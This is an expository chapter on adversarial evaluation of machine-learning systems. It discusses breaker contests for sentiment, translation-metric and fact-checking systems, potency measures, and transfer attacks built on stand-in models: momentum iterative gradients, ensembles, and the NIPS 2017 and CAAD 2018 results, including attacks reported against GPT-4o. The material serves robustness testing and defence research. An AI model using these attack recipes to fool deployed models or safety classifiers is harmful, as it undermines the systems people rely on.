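Both hand-written sets beat both automatic ones. VTeX trained a network to copy review sentences, then retrained copies of it on favourable or hostile reviews, hoping each copy would shift sentences towards the sentiment of its reviews. Half the output contained gaps for unknown words, and much of the rest was unchanged. Melbourne's program chose which words to replace, and its set matched the hand-written ones against only one classifier, a network Melbourne had built. Four teams are too few to settle whether people write better items than programs, and today's programs write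 far better than these did.

On most of the successful pairs, the classifiers tended to fail together, even though some counted word sequences and others built a sentence's meaning by following its grammatical structure. This is encouraging for a breaker who can't see the target system, because an edit that fools several known designs has a fair chance of fooling an unknown one.

The published break rates seem to disagree. Mahler and colleagues report that Ohio State's pairs broke the classifiers 72.6% of the time on average. In the overview by Ettinger and colleagues, the share of test cases that broke each classifier ranges from 24.39% to 28.57%. Ohio State counted only its own 99 pairs, while the overview pooled all four teams, including VTeX's weak entry, but pooling can't explain the whole gap. The teams submitted roughly 300 pairs, so a 25% rate would mean about 75 broken pairs per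 classifier. Ohio State's pairs would account for about 72 of those, leaving about three for the other three teams, including the winner.

The most likely explanation is that the overview divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences, which is twice the number of pairs. Ohio State's score supports this. With a break rate of 72.6%, a score of 28.66 would require the classifiers to average about 39% accuracy on ordinary reviews, which is worse than chance. With half that break rate, 36.3%, the same score would require a believable 79%. If this is right, each classifier broke on about half of all the pairs, with rates near 80% for Utrecht's set and under 20% for VTeX's.

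The choice of builder measure also affected the ranking. Strawman had the best average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), at 0.528, but the phrase-based network broke on the fewest pairs. Mahler and colleagues noticed that two classifiers with some of the worst F1 scores on Ohio State's sentences had respectable break rates. These two sometimes answered "neutral", which was never a correct label. When they did so for both sentences of a pair, the pair didn't count as a break because both answers were wrong.

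### Challenge sets at WMT

The format is still used at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where the target systems are metrics, programs that grade translations. The organisers of WMT's *Challenge Sets Subtask* borrowed the idea from the film-review contest in 2022. Each item that year paired a good translation with an incorrect one. For example, the German word "Schuppen" can mean dandruff or flakes, so a metric should prefer "The shampoo helps against dandruff" to "The shampoo helps against flakes". This is a minimal pair for a system that outputs a number. The breaker only has to know which translation deserves the higher grade, not what either grade should be.

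The task has three rounds. In the breaking round, breakers send in their sets. In the scoring round, the metrics' builders run them on those sets. In the analysis round, the breakers get back every metric's grade for every item and work out what went wrong. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report on four such sets:

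| Challenge set | What it tests | Items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | translations that begin faithfully, then drift off into fluent irrelevance | 3,326 | widely used metrics often give them high grades |
| GAMBIT+ | masculine and feminine translations of the same job title | 289,443 | every metric analysed grades the two differently |
| MSLC25 | poor translations, empty text, the wrong language | 369 | some metrics give unexpected grades |
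| SSA-MTE | translation involving African languages | 12,769 | most metrics agree only weakly with human graders |

GAMBIT+ shows how to design a test of translation metrics so that nobody has to decide the correct grade. Its source sentences don't specify the worker's gender, so the masculine and feminine translations are equally good and a fair metric should give them nearly the same grade. The average gap between the two grades was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one.

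WMT (2026) kept the three rounds. Breakers had to submit by 16 July and builders by 2 August, and the grades were due back on 3 August, four days before the deadline for papers. Its detailed rules also introduced a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per breaker. GAMBIT+ would have exceeded that at four tokens per item, so breakers now have to select their items more carefully. The October programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), includes several new challenge sets. One of them, QEbreak, is a "pre-registered audit" of how metrics treat omissions and additions. Pre-registration means committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing any results, which is easy in a contest where the items are final before anyone runs a metric on them. The findings paper's title highlights the competitiveness of compact open models, which concerns the metrics more than the attacks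 on them.

A WMT breaker gets far more detail than a score-only breaker, but too late to revise the set that year. The detail is especially useful for finding bad items, because the breaker can reread any item that every metric "fails."

### When the item is wrong

Breakers in the film-review contest labelled their own items, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of the labels questionable. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil had warned that other people might not share their judgments. One of their items, which they labelled favourable, describes an actor's "smoldering, humorless intensity that's hilarious", but a reader could easily take this for mockery.

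A more troubling case from the Ohio State team was a review of a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that was "just willing enough to swoon in its own weird embrace". The team labelled the review favourable, but all six classifiers labelled it hostile. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the classifiers could not detect the positive force of "just ... enough". That may be right, but the team's label looks doubtful, and a wrong label would have produced the same result.

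Under score-only access, the breaker can't even see that such an item needs a second look. Suppose the hidden sentiment classifier is perfect and the breaker has mislabelled 10 of 50 items. The classifier scores 80%, just as it would if every label were right and it had made ten real mistakes. In general,

$$\text{observed failure rate} = c\,t + (1-c)\,w,$$

where *c* is the correctness rate (the share of items that are well formed and correctly labelled), *t* is the system's failure rate on those items and *w* is its failure rate on the rest. The breaker sees only the left-hand side.

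Searching by score makes the problem of wrong labels worse. A mislabelled item lowers the score by the same two points as a real failure, so a breaker who keeps the lowest-scoring families tends to keep those with the worst labels. A better target system doesn't help, because it disagrees with wrong labels more reliably. The risk grows when programs write the items, and WMT now mentions language models as a way to create test suites for its translation systems.

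### FEVER and the potency measure

Labelling is harder for fact-checking items because they can be wrong in more ways. In FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a system reads a short claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. For the first two answers, the system must also return the sentences that justify its answer. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the system gets the label right and, where evidence is required, also finds it.

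Breakers in the FEVER 2.0 contest attacked systems that judge whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. For example, Wikipedia refutes the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, since Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it. A breaker can reword the claim and keep the label, or insert "not" and change the label to "supported". The original evidence still applies either way, so the breaker doesn't need to search for more.

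In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a measure that takes bad items into account. They call it potency. For an attack *a* on a set of systems *S*,

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(1 - f_{s,a}\big),$$

where *f* is a system's score on the attack's items, between 0 and 1, and *cₐ* is the attack's correctness rate. Without the factor *cₐ*, the result is the raw potency, or average failure rate. An attack that makes systems fail on 60% of its items has a potency of 54% if nine in ten items are correct and 30% if only half are.

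### Three ways of making items, compared

Thorne and colleagues applied three methods to 9,999 existing FEVER claims. They tested the resulting claims on the four systems that had done best in the first FEVER contest and on two simpler baselines.

The first method used only the training data. The researchers identified the most common claim patterns and wrote 61 rules for rewriting them. Nineteen rules kept the meaning, for example by turning "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X". Another 19 added a simple negation, and 23 combined negation with more complex rewording. The researchers used these rules to generate 21,348 new claims without querying any target system.

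Another method, Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules (SEARs, 2018), requires querying a model. It generates paraphrases by machine translation, looks for ones that change the model's answer, and extracts replacement rules that apply to many sentences, such as changing "movie" to "film". Thorne and colleagues used it to query the winner of the first FEVER contest. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims, so learning rules from 9,999 claims took more than two months, compared with about a day for 1,000. Thorne and colleagues also tried SEARs rules that other researchers had learned from a film-review classifier.

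The remaining method replaced nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, then translated each claim into another language and back. It discarded the quarter of the results that the translation model rated least likely and the quarter it rated most likely, where some claims merely repeated words.

The researchers scored the systems on a balanced sample of 1,000 claims per method and estimated correctness from a blind check of about 100.

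| Method | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| SEARs, from 9,999 claims | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| SEARs, from 1,000 claims | 53.9 | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| SEARs, from film reviews | 47.4 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The correctness rates largely determine the order. The synonym method caused the most failures but still came last, because two thirds of its claims were bad. It chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and replaced names with pronouns, which made claims impossible to look up. SEARs often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", which changed a claim's meaning but not its label. The hand-written rules produced bad claims less often, though one turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called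 Chinatown's producer". If the best SEARs set had kept its raw potency and matched the hand-written rules' correctness rate, it would have reached about 52%. Most of its 20-point deficit therefore comes from bad claims.

Zero is the wrong baseline for potency. The six systems already failed on 44.8% of the original claims, so submitting them unchanged gave a potency of 43.5%. A breaker with any of the automatic sets would have achieved higher potency by submitting the original claims.

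Potency is also flawed, because multiplying by the correctness rate assumes that systems fail equally often on good and bad items, or *t* = *w* in the earlier equation. If a system failed on every bad item and no good one, an attack with half its items correct would still have a potency of 25%. A breaker wants items that are both correct and failed, but the published figures only give limits for their share. For the hand-written rules, bad items can account for at most 10.5 points of the 63.2, which leaves at least 52.7%. Unmodified claims could reach at most 44.8%, so the rules' lead doesn't depend on the assumption. The best SEARs set could lie anywhere from about 20% to 54%, so it may be better or worse than the unmodified claims. Against the four stronger systems, every failure on the synonym claims could have come from a bad item.

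Sampling error also makes a correctness rate estimated from 100 items uncertain by up to ten points either way. The hand-written rules would still rank first, but the difference in correctness between the two-month and one-day versions of SEARs (62.5% against 55%) could be chance.

### Why the rules worked

The rules mostly reordered words and added small ones, so systems that searched Wikipedia by keyword still found the evidence. In most of them, the share of evidence found fell by only five or six points. The systems had more trouble judging the claims. Even when the researchers gave the baselines' two judging components the correct evidence, accuracy fell from about 83% to 62%. Negations did more damage than rewordings in all but one system. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the systems relied on how many words the claim and the evidence shared, which adding "not" barely changes.

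The system least affected overall was a transformer, a type of neural network, that had come fourth in the original contest. Its resilience, the average of its scores across the attacks weighted by each attack's correctness rate, was 58.7%, against 51.1% for the contest's winner. Part of its advantage came from often answering "not enough information", the one answer that needs no evidence. A breaker who saw only one overall score would have thought the system robust and couldn't have spotted this habit.

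### Does this mean probing doesn't help?

The comparison does not prove that a breaker does better without querying the target, even though SEARs lost against the very system it had queried. The contest winner scored almost the same on the best SEARs set (47.9%) as on the hand-written rules (48.9%), and the rules were correct far more often.

But the two methods differ in more than access. The 61 hand-written rules could reverse a label, as 42 of them did, whereas SEARs, which learns its rules automatically, looks only for changes that keep the meaning and so can't use negation. SEARs also needs human supervision. When crowd workers vetted its rules in the original 2018 study, they accepted 86.6% for sentiment analysis but only 43.5% for questions about images. A similar check on the FEVER rules might have caught the switch from "a" to "the". Potency is also averaged over six systems, which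 puts an attack fitted to one system at a disadvantage. Thorne and colleagues didn't test what most people would mean by probing, where a person questions the system, forms a theory and then writes careful items. Their result shows that good hand-written items can beat one automatic querying method, but it doesn't show that access is worthless.

### Checking items before sending them

A breaker who will see only a score has to find the bad items beforehand. The work of these teams suggests a procedure:

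1. Write down the suspected weakness for each family and the wrong answer expected on each item. If nobody can say what a failure would show, drop the item.
2. Give the items to someone who didn't write them, without the labels or explanations and with the two halves of each pair separated. Keep only items on which this person's label matches the writer's. An item that takes an argument to defend isn't a fair test.
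3. Check whatever else the task requires. For FEVER, the sentence has to be grammatical, it has to name people and things in full, and the evidence has to settle the claim.
4. When rules or programs generate the items, read several outputs from every rule. A random sample of 100 items from 61 rules contains fewer than two per rule on average, so a bad rule can easily escape it.
5. Estimate the correctness rate of each family separately. If 95 of 100 sampled items are good, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%.
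6. Score the unedited originals as a separate submission. Otherwise a low score on the edited items may only show that the originals were hard.
7. Recheck the lowest-scoring family before writing more of it, preferably with a new reader, because that is where labelling errors are most likely to have collected. If the organiser later releases individual results, start with the items that every system failed.

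## Attacking a stand-in model

The breakers in the last section needed an idea of where a system was weak before they could write anything. With photographs, a breaker can have a computer search for weaknesses without querying the target system. The breaker downloads a model with public weights, called a stand-in, calculates which small changes to a photograph make the stand-in fail, and submits the altered photograph in the hope that the target fails too. An input built to fool the stand-in transfers if it also fools the target.

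The breaker also rarely has to relabel altered photographs. Researchers commonly cap the change to each pixel at 16 brightness levels out of 255, which is too little to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original label still applies.

Kurakin and colleagues report transfer rates from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) explain that different models learn similar boundaries between classes near any one photograph, so a change that moves the photograph across the stand-in's boundary has a fair chance of moving it across the target's too. But the boundaries aren't identical, and Suya and colleagues point out that success also depends on finding changes that aren't specific to the stand-in. Dong and colleagues developed a method for finding such changes,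 which won both attack tracks of the 2017 image contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

### One large step or ten small ones

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the stand-in's gradient once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *y* its true label and *J* the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes every pixel by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss changed at a constant rate, no other change within the allowance would raise it more. In practice the rate varies, so one large step often misses the change that would raise the loss most.

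The iterative version takes *T* small steps of size α = ε/*T* and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big).$$

Dong and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on 1,000 photographs, using Inception v3, a widely used classifier, as the stand-in. An attack with ten small steps fooled Inception v3 every time, while an attack with one large step fooled it 72% of the time. On every other model they tried, the ten-step attack did worse than the one-step attack, and success rates fell as the number of steps increased.

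The explanation is overfitting to the stand-in. Near a photograph, each model has small regions of images that it alone gets wrong. An attack that takes small steps, always along the steepest gradient, tends to end up in one of the stand-in's regions, so the resulting image doesn't fool other models. A single large step is too coarse to find these regions.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues kept the small steps but based each one on a running total of the gradients so far:

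$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. With μ = 0, the method is the plain iterative attack. With μ = 1, which worked best, the method adds up all the gradients.

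Suppose an attack takes four steps of four brightness levels each, and the gradients for one pixel are +3, −1, +2 and −1. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which leaves it where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, all positive, so the pixel moves up every time and ends 16 levels brighter. Momentum keeps the direction that dominates across steps and discards brief reversals, which are more likely to come from quirks of the stand-in. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They also mention that momentum may help simply because steadier steps change the image more overall.

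The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each model when Inception v3 was the stand-in. The model in the last column had gone through adversarial training, meaning its developers included altered images in the training data to make it more resistant.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
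| Ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Momentum roughly doubled the transfer of the ten-step attack, but adversarial training still stopped most of the images.

### Several stand-ins at once

An image that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on a quirk of any of them. Dong and colleagues therefore combined the models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities:

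$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

The attack treats this weighted average as the output of one large model and follows its gradient. With momentum and three stand-ins, it fooled Inception v3, which was not one of the three, 87.9% of the time. Attacks using only one of the stand-ins succeeded between 54 and 70% of the time. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of their logits gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%. Dong and colleagues think that logits preserve more detail. For example, probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are almost equal, but the underlying logits differ a good deal.

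Building an adversarial image can be compared to training a model. The stand-ins are the training data, and transfer corresponds to how well a trained model handles new data. Taking too many steps against one stand-in is like training too long on too little data. The comparison also suggests that a tester can estimate transfer without access to the target by leaving one stand-in out when building the images and measuring how often they fool it. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, did this before the contest. The images fooled an ordinary held-out model 92% of the time and two adversarially trained ones about 60% of the time.

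### The 2017 contest

The final round ran 156 attacks against 107 defences. Of the attacks, 91 were untargeted, which could cause any wrong answer, and 65 were targeted, which had to cause a specified wrong answer. Teams could practise on the same 1,000 images used in the three development rounds. The final round used 5,000 secret images, and each batch had a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels. An untargeted attack's score was its average success rate across all the defences, and a defence's score was its average accuracy across all the attacks.

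A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack ran ten momentum steps against eight public models, four of them adversarially trained, and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average. The organisers' best baseline, the one-step method, fooled them 34.6% of the time.

Targeted attacks were much weaker, and the winner's 40.2% makes them look better than they were. The team had found no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it attacked the public models that other teams were most likely to build their defences on. Most of its successes were therefore probably white-box attacks in effect, against models that both sides had downloaded. Untargeted attacks must have had some of the same help, because teams could guess a good deal about the defences they couldn't see.

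After the contest, the organisers also calculated each entry's worst case. For a defence, this is its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most, and for an untargeted attack, it is the success rate against the defence that resisted it best.

| Entry | Rank | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's untargeted attack | 1 | 78.2 | 13.6 |
| Huang's untargeted attack | 2 | 77.7 | 34.1 |
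| Tsinghua's defence | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| Rafael Moraes's defence | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |

Huang's attack had the highest worst case of any attack, at 34.1%, and Moraes's defence had the highest of any defence, at 53.6%. Every targeted attack had a worst case of zero.

### What the gap says about attackers who can't probe

The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores. They fooled the Tsinghua defence on an average of 4.7% of images, but one fooled it on 88.2%. Given that average, at most seven of the 145 could have done that well. An attacker with all 145 programs and no feedback would probably have chosen a weak one.

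The average therefore describes a defence facing attackers who can't tell which of their attacks is working. The worst case is a better guide to attackers who can tell, since they will use their best attack. Even the worst case probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the Tsinghua team were the only attackers with access to the defence, and they built their own attacks on public models.

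A breaker can close much of this gap without probing. In a batch of 50 images, a typical attack would have fooled the Tsinghua defence on two or three, and the strongest on about 44, so one score per attack is enough to see the difference. The development rounds didn't allow this, because each attack's score was an average over all the defences.

An attacker who can't see even a score might reasonably prefer Huang's attack to the winner's. It does half a point worse on average but much better against the most difficult defence.

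Some of the defences worked partly because the attackers' stand-ins lacked one of their components. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, ran each image through a median filter, which smooths out isolated odd pixels, before giving it to adversarially trained models. In Berdibekov's tests, an attack on four such models fooled one of them on every image without the filter and on 33% of images with it. The runners-up, who resized and padded each image at random, raised a public model's contest score from 77.3% to 92.4% without retraining it. An attacker who knew about either step could have added it to the stand-in.

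### The later fate of the winning defence

The Tsinghua defence was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before a classifier sees the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe how it developed. They first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. On one set of attacks it removed more than 60% of the noise, yet the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The noise that remained was small, but it grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. They then trained the denoiser to restore what the classifier computes from the image instead, by minimising

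$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1,$$

where *x* is the original image, *x̂* the denoised one and *f_l* the output of one of the classifier's last layers. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to about 70%. The contest entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. The attacks used the gradients of the classifier without the denoiser, so the undefended classifier was a stand-in for the defended one.

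The following year, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and computed gradients through both. They ran a standard iterative attack with a limit of 4 brightness levels, a quarter of the contest's largest limit. Accuracy fell to 0%, and they could also make the network give whichever wrong answer they chose for every image. The attack needed no new technique because the denoiser is an ordinary network with no randomness. They used the team's released code and trained models, and don't mention whether these matched the four-classifier contest entry. Since both use the same design, averaging four copies seems unlikely to have protected the entry.

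Attackers soon fooled the denoiser without using its gradients, too. A follow-up contest in 2018 had almost the same rules but doubled the largest allowance to 32 levels. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) tested attacks on the 2017 defences with 1,000 images. Tsinghua's own momentum attack, cut to seven steps to meet a stricter time limit, fooled the denoiser 69.9% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' winning entry fooled it every time, using a network trained in advance to turn clean photographs into adversarial ones, as one of the 2017 teams had done. The doubled allowance must have helped, as must the choice of stand-ins, which included two of the denoiser's four classifiers.

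That network's images made most classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle". Sharma and colleagues exploited this weakness by adding a rule to their own defence that replaced this answer with the classifier's second choice, which raised accuracy against the attack from 24% to 42%. They could write the rule only because they knew which attack would be used.

### How well transfer works now

Image attacks transfer far better today. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests more than a hundred transfer methods under the same conditions. Most untargeted attacks used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, as the stand-in and were tested on 1,000 images with an allowance of 16 levels. The published averages include the stand-in, but the last column below covers only the other seven classifiers and five defences.

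| Attack (% of images that fooled the model) | Inception v3 | ViT, a vision transformer | 2017 denoiser | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 32.8 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 28.7 |
| Ten steps | 17.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 21.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 37.4 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 33.1 |
| OPS, the best in the benchmark | 98.7 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.4 |

Ten plain steps still transfer worse than one, the same pattern seen in 2017. OPS sums gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image, so quirks that depend on exact pixel values have little effect. The extra gradients take computing time, and Wang and colleagues want researchers to report how much.

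Progress has been less steady than the table suggests. Several newer methods did no better than older ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to papers comparing their attacks with weak ones. Some of the percentages also need a baseline. Even weak attacks "fooled" the adversarially trained model on about 40% of images, probably because it gets many unaltered images wrong. OPS fooled that model on 60.9% of images, so its real effect is closer to 20 percentage points than 60.

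Targeted attacks now transfer too, though less reliably. One method, L2T, made the other ordinary classifiers give the chosen wrong answer on 42 to 94% of images, but succeeded on less than 3% against four of the five defences. Another method, OPS, succeeded on 13 to 34% of images against those classifiers and 36 to 70% against the defences.

More stand-ins help as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks with up to 64 classifiers at once and an allowance of 8 levels. The success rate followed

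$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where *T* is now the number of stand-ins. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 helps no more than going from one to two. (The formula has to fail eventually, since success can't exceed 100%.) Simple averaging breaks down with so many models because their gradients point in different directions and cancel out, so Liu and colleagues used a method that favours directions the models share. Against the 2017 denoiser, the larger sets raised success by more than 70 points. With a group of image encoders as stand-ins, they report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024 that accepts both images and text.

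### What predicts transfer

The choice of stand-in can matter more than the choice of attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack averaged 33% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the stand-in. It averaged 86% when the ResNet-50 was first fine-tuned so that its gradients followed the distribution of real images in each class.

Adversarially trained stand-ins also seem to help. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that attacks built on the adversarially trained ones transferred better than attacks built on standard ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this. It ranked 68 defended models by resistance to white-box attack, divided them into ten groups and found no correlation between a stand-in's resistance and transfer. But every model in that comparison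 had a defence, and having one may help even if a stronger one adds nothing. A moderate correlation is also easy to miss with only ten groups.

Similarity to the target is the most plausible general predictor of whether an attack will transfer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that attacks lose more in transfer the more the stand-ins' weaknesses differ from those of the possible targets. A tester who doesn't know the target should therefore choose stand-ins that cover the main possibilities. The paper recommends convolutional networks (such as ResNet) and transformer-like networks, each with and without adversarial training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that defences of the same family share sensitive pixels, and favours stand-ins with few sensitive pixels. It also cautions that the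 common test with a single undefended ResNet-50 can overstate how well attacks transfer.

Published transfer rates are also optimistic because the stand-in is often similar to the target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that add one fixed pattern to many images. It finds that researchers often assume knowledge of the target's training data and number of classes, which inflates the measured transfer rates. A tester facing a system trained on private data should expect lower rates than the published ones.

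### Text

There is much less evidence for language models. Wang and colleagues review attacks on them but give no transfer rates. They do describe the familiar problem that replacing the most influential words one at a time tends to get stuck on solutions that work only for the model used to find them.

Testers can also try to improve transfer by combining stand-ins. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) tests each altered sentence on several versions of BERT, an older language model, and keeps it only if it fools at least half of them. In one example, "poor stability" becomes "inadequate stability". The paper argues that the more models a sentence fools, the more likely it is to transfer.

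One attack in the last section's fact-checking experiments used a film-review classifier as a distant stand-in. The rules learned from it barely raised the fact-checkers' failure rate, and half of the resulting claims were bad. Word substitutions have no equivalent of a 16-level limit, so each one risks changing the correct label. Hand-written edits transferred better in the film-review contest. For text, a stand-in may be most useful for checking items that a person has written.

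## Spending a limited number of scored submissions

A breaker can attack a stand-in model as often as it likes, but the target system may accept only a few submissions, so the breaker has to choose which attack families to submit. The FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019 is a useful case because its organisers published results by attack family and three teams described their attacks.

### The FEVER 2.0 contest

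In the contest's three phases, builders submitted fact-checking systems, breakers attacked them, and fixers tried to repair the weaknesses. The breakers faced eight systems: the four best from the first FEVER contest, a simple baseline and three newcomers. While they prepared, they could send 50 items twice a day to an online sandbox, which returned each system's FEVER score (the share of claims with the right label and, where required, the right evidence). At that rate, testing 1,000 items once would take ten days.

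A final set could contain up to 1,000 claims, split equally among supported, refuted and "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues had annotators check every claim, then released half of each set to the fixers and kept the other half as a blind test.

| Breaker | Items in the blind half | Correctness rate (%) | Raw potency (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
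| CUNLP | 501 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 55.8 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.7 | 79.7 | 51.5 |
| Rule-based baseline | 498 | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.7 |

TMLab, from Samsung's research centre in Poland, won with only 155 items in total. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019, *TMLab*) adapted the language model GPT-2 to write claims from two linked Wikipedia articles and a list of suggested words. They reasoned that a claim mixing facts from several sources would be hard to check against any one sentence. One generated claim, about a Danish photographer, was "Hoile's true interest is in fact the Swedish progressive metal band, Stockholm."

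Two linguists labelled the generated claims and agreed on only 58.5% of them. About 73% of the claims were false and 4% were true, so the team wrote 51 more by hand to balance the set. The handwritten claims used double negatives, comparisons, words with several meanings and phrases from unrelated articles.

CUNLP, a team from Columbia University, submitted 1,000 claims. The team chose its families of claims partly from the results of its own earlier system (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020, *DeSePtion*). That system had found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence of evidence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. The team also looked at claims on which three leading systems disagreed, and found that these most often involved numbers and dates. Neither check needed any contest submissions. The team then wrote claims that combined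 facts from several pages, and claims that required date arithmetic, for example by replacing "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005".

Kim and Allan (2019), a two-person team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe 203 items of seven types in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*. For nearly every type, they give the wrong answer they expected from systems. Half the items came from one template, SubsetNum, which relies on the inference that if region A lies inside region B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. Another type, EntityLess, left out the name a system would need for its search. To refute "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents", for example, a system has to find the article on Harvard, which the claim doesn't mention.

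The organisers built the baseline from 65 rewriting rules that closely resemble the hand-written rules discussed earlier (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019, *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*).

Kim and Allan's items caused slightly more failures than the winner's, but over a third of their items were bad. With TMLab's correctness rate, the team would have scored 67.6% and narrowly won. The worst type was NotClear, built on Wikipedia sentences that describe something as uncertain. The team labelled these claims "not enough information", and the annotators rejected 17 of the 20 in the blind half. The team couldn't have detected this problem from a low score, because wrong labels also lower the score.

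TMLab's win is less secure than its 11-point lead suggests. With 79 items, its potency has a standard error of about five points, so the lead is roughly two standard errors. The two-point gap between NbAuzDrLqg and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

### Results by attack family

The organisers also published results for each family, counting only correct items and leaving out families with five or fewer of them. Each result is the average score of the eight systems, so a low score means a strong attack.

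| Breaker | Attack family | Items | FEVER score (%) | Label correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbAuzDrLqg | SubsetNum | 38 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| TMLab | Paraphrase | 9 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| CUNLP | Multi-hop temporal reasoning | 24 | 8.3 | 24.5 |
| CUNLP | Date manipulation | 94 | 27.5 | 34.2 |
| CUNLP | Word replacement | 71 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| CUNLP | Multi-hop reasoning | 130 | 31.5 | 51.6 |
| TMLab | AI generated | 44 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
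| CUNLP | Conjunction | 50 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| CUNLP | Phrasal additions | 20 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | NotEnoughInfo | 18 | 76.4 | 76.4 |

The systems had a FEVER score of zero on both SubsetNum and Paraphrase, but for different reasons. On SubsetNum they usually got the label wrong, while on Paraphrase they got it right 43% of the time but never found the right evidence. A breaker who saw only the FEVER score could not have told whether the systems had misjudged the claim or failed to find the evidence, and so would not have known which kind of item to write next.

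The item counts are also small. A system that would score 28% on a large set of Paraphrase claims has a one-in-20 chance of scoring zero on nine of them. With SubsetNum's 38 items, a system with the same chance of scoring zero would score only about 8% on a large set, but the 38 items all came from one template and test one inference.

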